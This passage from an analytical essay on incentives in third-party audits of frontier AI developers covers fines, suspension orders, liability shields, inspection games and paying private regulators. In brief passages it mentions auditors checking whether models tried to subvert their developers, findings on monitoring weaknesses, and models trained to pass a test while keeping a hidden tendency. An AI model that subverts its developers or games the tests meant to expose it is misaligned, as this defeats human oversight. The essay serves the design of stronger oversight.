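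A limit on the share of an assessor's income that comes from any one client would be hard to apply. Other professions often set it at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An assessor paid equally by every client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15% and ten to keep to 10%, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit might be necessary, or that firms could also audit smaller AI companies. They wanted the field to make progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the client. METR's donations are one such way, but a group funded by donations can grow only as fast as its donors allow.

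The AI Evaluator Forum, an association in the field, has issued its first standard, AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard says that an assessor's pay must not depend on its results and that the assessor must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also says assessors should be free to choose their own methods and measures. Assessors can have this freedom without being able to choose what they assess. For example, METR's agreement with OpenAI lets it investigate the training run as it likes but not choose a different one.

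Brundage and colleagues also propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which tell readers how much they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
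| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, test logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment and secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internal parameters, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections of sites and hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

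They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's present access to Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, but it falls short of AAL-3 because METR is barred from information about model architecture. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but auditors at that level should also interview staff across the company, and OpenAI chooses whom Apollo interviews.

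At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. That assumption is reasonable when the company has invited the auditor in and risks little by answering honestly, but it is harder to defend when an honest answer could lead to a large fine.

### Reporting when little follows

So far, companies have mostly faced embarrassment and some repair work when an assessor reported bad news. METR and Redwood's findings about OpenAI's monitoring, for example, led to software patches. Companies also chose to take part, and one with something serious to hide could decline. The record therefore offers evidence of how assessors behave when the client is willing and the sanction is light, but little evidence of how they would behave if a finding could shut down a product.

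Companies bargained over scope, redactions and which employees an assessor could meet even when the main risk was bad publicity or a leak. A company that expected a report to bring a fine would have more reason to insist on such limits. But public promises made in September seem to have strengthened the assessors' position, because a company that had promised employee-like access had to explain why it was offering less.

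In November California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR and Redwood had published their findings on that attack months before the suit. One claim Apollo is now testing is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. If Apollo finds that they have tried to, its report could become evidence against the company that gave it access.

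## Fines, suspension and liability applied to AI audits

Assessors at AI companies have so far reported findings that had little effect on the companies. Illinois, the European Union and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would attach fines, suspension orders or consequences in court to such findings. No auditor has yet reported under the American rules, and the European fines are new, so predictions about how auditors will behave rely on theoretical models and evidence from other industries.

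### Fines worth a few hours of revenue

A developer at Illinois's $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. At that rate, its revenue equals the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation in about 18 hours, and the $3 million maximum for a later violation in just over two days.

A $1 million fine gives the developer little reason to pressure its auditor. If an unreported violation has a 10% chance of being exposed, the bargaining model implies that the developer would pay at most $900,000 to keep it out of the report. It would probably lose more than that in customers and reputation if it were caught trying.

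The fine gives the developer little reason to comply either. Suppose its safety framework requires a month of testing before a release, and each day of delay costs $200,000. Skipping the tests saves $6 million and costs at most $1 million in fines, even if the auditor always finds and reports the breach. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million. A fine that large would make testing the less expensive choice for this developer, but not for one that loses $20 million a day by waiting.

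A fine is only one consequence of a bad report. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. An operator that fails the audit pays a fine and then has to do the unlearning it avoided, which makes its model perform worse. An Illinois developer would likewise have to add the safeguards it had skipped and publish the auditor's criticism. These other consequences do not depend on the size of the fine. AI companies have bargained over scope and redactions when they faced no fine, and auditors in Gujarat hid violations that would have brought their clients little more than a letter.

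Tripling a fine this small would therefore probably have no measurable effect on auditors. In Illinois, the reporting rate is likely to depend more on the developer's freedom to replace its auditor and on which deviations auditors consider "material".

If the size of a fine ever makes an AI evaluator hesitate to report a violation, this is more likely under the European rules than under American state laws, because European fines are larger. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. If a deal to conceal the violation had a 10% chance of exposure, ruling it out would take €2.7 billion in penalties for concealment, and the AI Act sets none for outside evaluators. The European Commission can reduce the risk by appointing its own experts.

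### A suspension worth $900 million

Suppose the US government suspends a model that brings its developer $20 million a day. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last 45 days, which would cost the developer $900 million. If a concealed danger has a 10% chance of coming to light, the bargaining condition requires concealment penalties of nine times that loss, or $8.1 billion. If a 90-day final order followed, the developer's total loss would rise to $2.7 billion and the required penalties to $24.3 billion.

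The developer could not easily avoid the loss by releasing a close copy. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

No penalty in the bill comes near $8.1 billion. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for misrepresenting its response to an audit, and fines at that rate would take 22 years to reach $8.1 billion. METR's donors have committed about $71 million, so a penalty that took everything METR has would also fall far short.

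The condition overstates the danger of an outright bribe, because the developer would have to arrange a secret payment of up to $810 million, which the assessor's staff, its bank or the developer's own employees might notice. METR takes no money from AI companies, and many people in this field chose it because they worry about catastrophes. Garoupa and Jellal's model, in which enforcers differ in how much they mind being corrupt, fits such people better than a model in which every auditor would accept a large enough bribe.

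Lost business is a more realistic pressure on a commercial IVO. Suppose that each of its clients is worth the same profit, and that any client it refers for suspension will dismiss it. A referral costs the IVO one client. Concealing the danger puts its licence at risk, and losing that costs it every client. With n clients and a chance of exposure d, the IVO gains by making the referral if

d × n > 1.

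For an IVO with five clients, the threat of losing its licence outweighs the threat of dismissal by one client only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. With two clients, the chance must be above 50%. An IVO with a single client would lose the same business either way, so the threat of losing its licence cannot outweigh the threat of dismissal. Only about five companies are likely to be large enough to need an IVO, and if each hired a different one, revocation would be a weak deterrent.

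An IVO would be more willing to refer than this calculation suggests, because its staff have careers to protect, it may have other work, and a developer would attract suspicion by dismissing an IVO that had just reported it to the government. If a referral raised the chance of dismissal by only 30 percentage points, an IVO with one client would report when the chance of exposure was above 30%.

A nonprofit such as METR could lose access, rather than fees, by reporting a developer, but it would also lose its donors and its purpose if it hid a danger that later killed people. Developers are likely to put pressure on both nonprofit and fee-paid assessors before the formal decision. A developer gains more by persuading an assessor that a risk is serious but not "imminent" than by asking it to suppress a referral.

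### Reports that may end up in court

Under California's SB 813, a court may take an audit into account when someone sues a developer over harm from its model. A clean report helps the defence, and a report of a weakness the developer never fixed helps the plaintiff.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of being sued for $5 billion and a 50% chance of losing if sued. A clean audit report lowers its chance of losing to 40%, which is worth $5 million on average. A report of an unrepaired weakness raises that chance to 80%, which costs it $15 million on average. If the audit costs $1 million, a developer that will not fix what the auditor finds should order one only if it is more than 80% sure of a clean result. Voluntary audits would then mostly cover companies that expected to pass, and their good results would be little evidence of how the others would perform.

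Developers can also influence what an auditor writes down. A developer worried about lawsuits will prefer a narrow scope, conclusions limited to a particular date, and doubts raised by telephone rather than in writing, because a written warning proves that it knew of the problem. Arlen identified the same problem in firms' investigations of their own employees. The audit becomes more useful to the developer if repairs count in its favour, since a report that records a weakness and its prompt repair is evidence of care.

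If victims could also sue the IVO after any catastrophe, it would have a strong reason to look hard for problems, but it might also hedge every sentence, refuse the riskiest developers or fail to find insurance. Immunity would let it write down a half-formed suspicion without fear that a plaintiff will later ask why it did not investigate further. Immunity is therefore likely to make IVOs more candid about what they find, but also less careful in their searches, because they would have one less reason to follow up a suspicion.

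The FRONTIER Act protects an independent verification organization (IVO) from lawsuits by people harmed after it fails to report a violation. This protection may weaken deterrence less than its wording suggests, because an IVO with assets of $10 million could never pay more than that towards a $5 billion claim. But the Act does not clearly protect an IVO from a developer that sues over a mistaken referral, so an IVO comparing the two risks would have a reason not to report.

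The sponsors' June draft already had this imbalance. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that it would give IVOs a liability shield while replacing the low caps on developers' penalties in state laws with up to $1 million per violation per day. The models imply the opposite approach, in which auditors stand to lose more by staying silent whenever the client's penalty rises. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbour, which would protect good-faith work only if the auditor followed established best practices and would leave no gap in liability.

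### When a missed danger outweighs a false alarm

A missed violation could do more harm in an AI audit than in most others. Suppose a mistaken suspension costs $900 million and an avoidable catastrophe does $10 billion of harm. The formula for doubtful evidence then implies that society should want a suspension whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 8%.

An IVO weighs its own losses. Suppose a mistaken referral would cost it $10 million in legal fees and lost trust. If it misses a real danger, it has a 10% chance of losing a licence worth $25 million, an average loss of $2.5 million. It will make a referral only if it is more than 80% sure. The table shows how that threshold changes:

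| Change | Confidence the IVO needs before a referral |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Chance of exposure rises to 50% | 44% |
| Protection from client lawsuits cuts the cost of a false alarm to $2 million | 44% |
| Both changes | 14% |
| No legal change, but the IVO counts 1% of the $10 billion harm as its own loss | 9% |

The last row shows how much the assessors' motives could matter. Assessors who give the harm even a hundredth of the weight society does would act almost as society wants without any change in the law. They would also raise many false alarms, since about ten in eleven referrals made at 9% confidence would be mistaken. Officials who received several mistaken referrals might start ignoring them all.

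Uncertain evidence also makes concealment harder to punish. Under the FRONTIER Act's open-ended standard, an IVO that has given in to its client can defend almost any answer as an honest judgement. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to a model or its use can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so the IVO can also blame a misleading conclusion on later changes. If a lenient IVO were penalised in only one case in a hundred, the penalties needed in the suspension example would rise from $8.1 billion to about $89 billion. No legislature could enact penalties that large, so the remedy has to be clearer evidence or a smaller sanction on the developer.

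### Why heavier fines can mean fewer checks

In economics, an inspection game has one player who may break a rule and another who may check for violations. Suppose a company gains $1 million by skipping a safeguard, and an auditor pays $100,000 to check thoroughly and earns $1 million for catching a violation. If the auditor always checked, the company would comply and the checks would earn the auditor nothing. But if the auditor never checked, the company would always skip the safeguard. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably.

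With a $5 million fine, the auditor checks 20% of the time, because at that rate the company's expected fine equals its gain from skipping the safeguard. With a $15 million fine, the auditor checks only about 7% of the time. The company skips the safeguard 10% of the time under both fines, because at that rate checking just pays for itself.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between a solver that does a task and an auditor that may check its work. A larger penalty for the solver makes audits rarer, and how often the solver behaves as intended depends only on the auditor's rewards. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, but offenders responded to the penalty more than the theory predicts. Heavier fines may therefore deter some violations in practice, even if auditors check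 less often. Laws that fix the number of audits per year prevent that drop in frequency, but auditors can still check less thoroughly.

### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

In *Both eyes open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han studied how a government should pay private regulators of AI companies. They started from Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's 2019 proposal for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets targets and companies must buy oversight from competing, licensed private regulators. IVOs follow the same idea.

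In the model, two companies race to develop a new AI capability. A company that skips safety precautions moves faster but risks a disaster. Each regulator decides whether to be thorough, which costs more, or lax. A thorough regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax regulator never does. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how safe to be. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

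Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay. A *bounty incentive* pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator and takes the money back from one that let an unsafe company through. If the extra cost of being thorough is 1 and the payment is 1.2, their formulas give these profits for the regulator:

| What the companies do | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: lax |
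|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

When regulators earn a bounty for catching unsafe companies, companies that expect a thorough regulator to catch them behave safely, so that regulator earns nothing. Regulators therefore learn to be lax, and companies return to cutting corners. Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator keeps its payment because the companies are safe, while a lax one loses it.

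In simulations over time of 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers, bounties had almost no effect. Vigilant incentives made many regulators thorough in cases where companies would otherwise cut corners even though everyone would be better off if they did not. Some regulators still became lax, because a lax regulator earns more than a thorough one when companies are always safe, as the top row shows. This allowed unsafe behaviour to return.

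Stricter regulation was not always better in the model. When the risk of disaster was low and the gain from speed was high, regulators slowed down companies that society would have wanted to move fast, and larger payments made this worse. A detection rate of about 60% worked best. A single government regulator with the same rate prevented more unsafe behaviour but also held back far more harmless work. These results depend on who bears the harm. When a disaster would hurt outsiders, and that harm was about a fifth as large as the benefit of getting new AI sooner, private regulators improved welfare much more and overregulation was less of a concern.

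Bova and colleagues found that lenient punishment is enough only when detection is reliable. But they thought that barring a powerful company from its market was implausible in practice, and cited Microsoft, which kept its markets despite legal action over anti-competitive behaviour. They would reserve a shutdown for truly reckless conduct.

The model optimistically assumes that the government always learns when a regulator has let an unsafe company through. If the government learns only 10% of the time, a lax regulator usually keeps the payment, so the payment has to be more than ten times the extra cost of thorough work, not just slightly more than that cost. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies independently.

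The scheme modelled by Bova and colleagues deals better with lax auditing than with concealment. Regulators in the model may be lax, but they never hide what they find. The paper discusses collusion without modelling it, and warns that the rewards a company could offer for approval might outweigh any payment from the government. Paying a regulator a few million dollars for vigilance would do little to prevent collusion with a developer that has $900 million at stake.

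The FRONTIER Act's licence rule resembles the vigilant incentive described by Bova and colleagues, since it punishes an IVO for a weakness it failed to report. But the bill revokes the whole licence, and the vigilant incentive takes back one payment. An official is more likely to impose the smaller penalty, and could impose it many times.

### The argument over the IVO model

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill's market in IVOs. He argues that competing specialists would keep up with the technology better than standards written into law. He also argues that IVOs would have a reason to do excellent work, because developers would not hire one known for slow or poor work and the government would revoke the licences of those that were biased or careless. Fathom makes a similar case for verifiers who are accountable for real-world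 results.

Developers free to avoid incompetent IVOs might also avoid strict ones. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they believe will judge them favourably, and in Chile competition from a single rival halved the number of cars that failed emissions tests. A lenient IVO can therefore have a good record with its clients while serving the public badly.

Accountability for results has a different weakness. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could operate for years before one exposed it. The bill partly addresses this by making inadequate safeguards grounds for revocation even if nothing has gone wrong, but that requires someone to re-examine models that an IVO has approved. King himself wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. The June draft would have given it $100 million a year.

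Other objections concern what IVOs would not review. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. King pointed out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before earning any revenue and never need an IVO, because the bill requires both high spending and high revenue, whereas he would require only one.

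An IVO that reports directly to the government is a clear improvement over an audit of whether a company followed its own rules. The case for an IVO is weaker if the alternative is a well-funded public inspectorate, because public inspectors have no clients to lose. However, it would be difficult to hire enough inspectors and pay them adequately.

### Changing what a finding leads to

Some remedies reduce the developer's loss from an honest report, and others raise the chance that silence comes to light. Applied to the suspension example, they have these effects:

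| Change to the example | Penalties for concealment needed |
|---|---|
| None | $8.1 billion |
| Backchecks raise the chance of exposure to 25% | $2.7 billion |
| Developer repairs the problem and avoids the order in four cases out of five | $1.6 billion |
| Each of six assessors has a 10% chance of disclosing a suppressed finding | $825 million |
| Order restricts one use of the model, at a cost of $1 million a day | $405 million |
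| Restricted use and disclosure by staff together | $41 million |

The FRONTIER Act has no step between an IVO's ignored recommendation and an emergency order. Graduated sanctions, which Fathom favours in some form, would fill that gap. An agency could set a deadline for repairs, then fine the developer, then restrict a risky use, and suspend the model only if these steps failed. An IVO could then report a moderate weakness without expecting the report to shut down its client's main product.

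A graduated scale also lets the IVO report a serious finding one step too low, as London juries did when they undervalued stolen goods. Such a report is usually better than none because the authority still learns that something is wrong. The penalties have to be severe enough that a rich developer does not treat them as a fee, and when the danger is immediate, the authority has to act without trying the lower steps first.

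*Separating the finding from the penalty* means asking the IVO what it observed and how sure it is, and leaving the consequence to an official. The FRONTIER Act does this in part, because the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to suspend a model. But the IVO's duty to refer a case begins only when it decides that a catastrophic risk is imminent. At Brumadinho, engineers with a worrying measurement had to choose between declaring a dam stable and stopping a mine. If an IVO had to report its test results and its estimate of the risk, but not whether the risk was imminent, its answer would be less closely tied to the penalty.

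The drawbacks are that officials would need enough expertise to interpret the results and might face political pressure to do nothing. Developers would also have reason to worry, because courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The administrative hearing before the final order would be their main protection against a mistaken referral, so it would also protect the IVO that made the referral.

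*Credit for prompt correction* makes an honest report less costly to the developer. The bill would normally allow repairs before a provisional order. If repairs prevented four out of five orders, the expected loss would fall from $900 million to $180 million. The developer would then have more reason to spend money on repairs than on arguing with its IVO.

The credit can encourage developers to break rules if violations go unpunished until someone finds them, as critics of corporate leniency argue. Developers who repeat a violation should get less credit. AI adds another difficulty, because a developer could train a model to pass the test that exposed a problem without removing the underlying tendency. The repair should therefore have to pass a test that the developer has not seen. The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check how well a developer had carried out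 corrective actions.

### Changing the auditor's position

The FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to report directly to the government, which Illinois does not require of its auditors. Even with direct reporting, the developer still has a chance to argue over a draft. Direct reporting could also make developers share less, since spies might steal secrets from government files. Letting officials read the material in a secure room would be safer than giving them a copy. Under the bill, officials who think a redaction in a published report is too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days.

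*Assignment and payment by a third party* has the best field evidence, although the Gujarat trial combined it with backchecks. For AI, the government or an independent body could collect a levy from developers, choose each developer's IVO and pay the IVO. A referral would then not lead to dismissal, and the condition on the number of clients would not apply.

A levy of $5 million a year would be a tiny expense for a company that had spent $10 billion on AI development in three years. The harder problem is the shortage of assessors. A random draw among three or four IVOs would soon assign a developer the same one again, and some would have conflicts of interest or lack the right expertise. Developers also have a legitimate interest in who sees their secrets, so the authority could let them object to a limited number of candidates. Random assignment would remove some of the competition King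 values, but IVOs could still compete for the authority's approval. If lawmakers let developers keep choosing their auditors, the standard terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues recommend could make it harder to shop for a favourable one.

*Backchecks* suit AI models in one respect, because a second assessor can test an exact copy of the model the first one tested, whereas a factory's pollution changes between visits. The developer would have to preserve that version, along with its settings and tools. Judgements about a company's management are harder to repeat, and two honest assessors may disagree about them.

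The small number of AI audits also weakens backchecks as a deterrent. If an authority backchecked 20% of an IVO's reports on a single developer, and the IVO reported twice a year, the chance of at least one backcheck would be 36% in a year and 74% in three. An IVO with a short time horizon might still risk a false report, so AI audits need a higher backcheck rate than Gujarat's. Brundage and colleagues also call for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects accounting firms, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Recent cuts to the accounting board's budget show that such a body can weaken.

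An authority could also test assessors on problems it has planted. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites a model by Rahman in which an owner keeps a monitor honest by occasionally arranging a violation and seeing whether the monitor reports it. Similarly, an authority could have a developer insert a hidden flaw into a copy of an AI model. The test would show whether the IVO looks carefully, but it would reveal less about collusion, because a developer that knew about the flaw would have no reason to ask the IVO to hide it.

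*Protected disclosure for auditors' staff* would let an individual assessor report a finding to the authority if the IVO suppressed it. In the suspension example, if six assessors each had a 10% chance of speaking up and decided independently, the chance of exposure would rise from 10% to 52%. Colleagues who share an office and an employer will not decide fully independently, so the real gain would be smaller.

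The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO refer any breach of the verification rules to the Attorney General, but it does not protect an employee who reports a breach that the IVO chose not to refer. Developers would object that staff who leaked their most valuable secrets could claim to be whistleblowers, and they might admit fewer assessors. A law could meet much of that objection by protecting only disclosures to a named office that can handle confidential material. It could also cover retaliation by both the IVO and the developer. Such a channel costs little compared with a second audit, and employees could use it to report softened wording and omissions that a repeat test of the model might miss.
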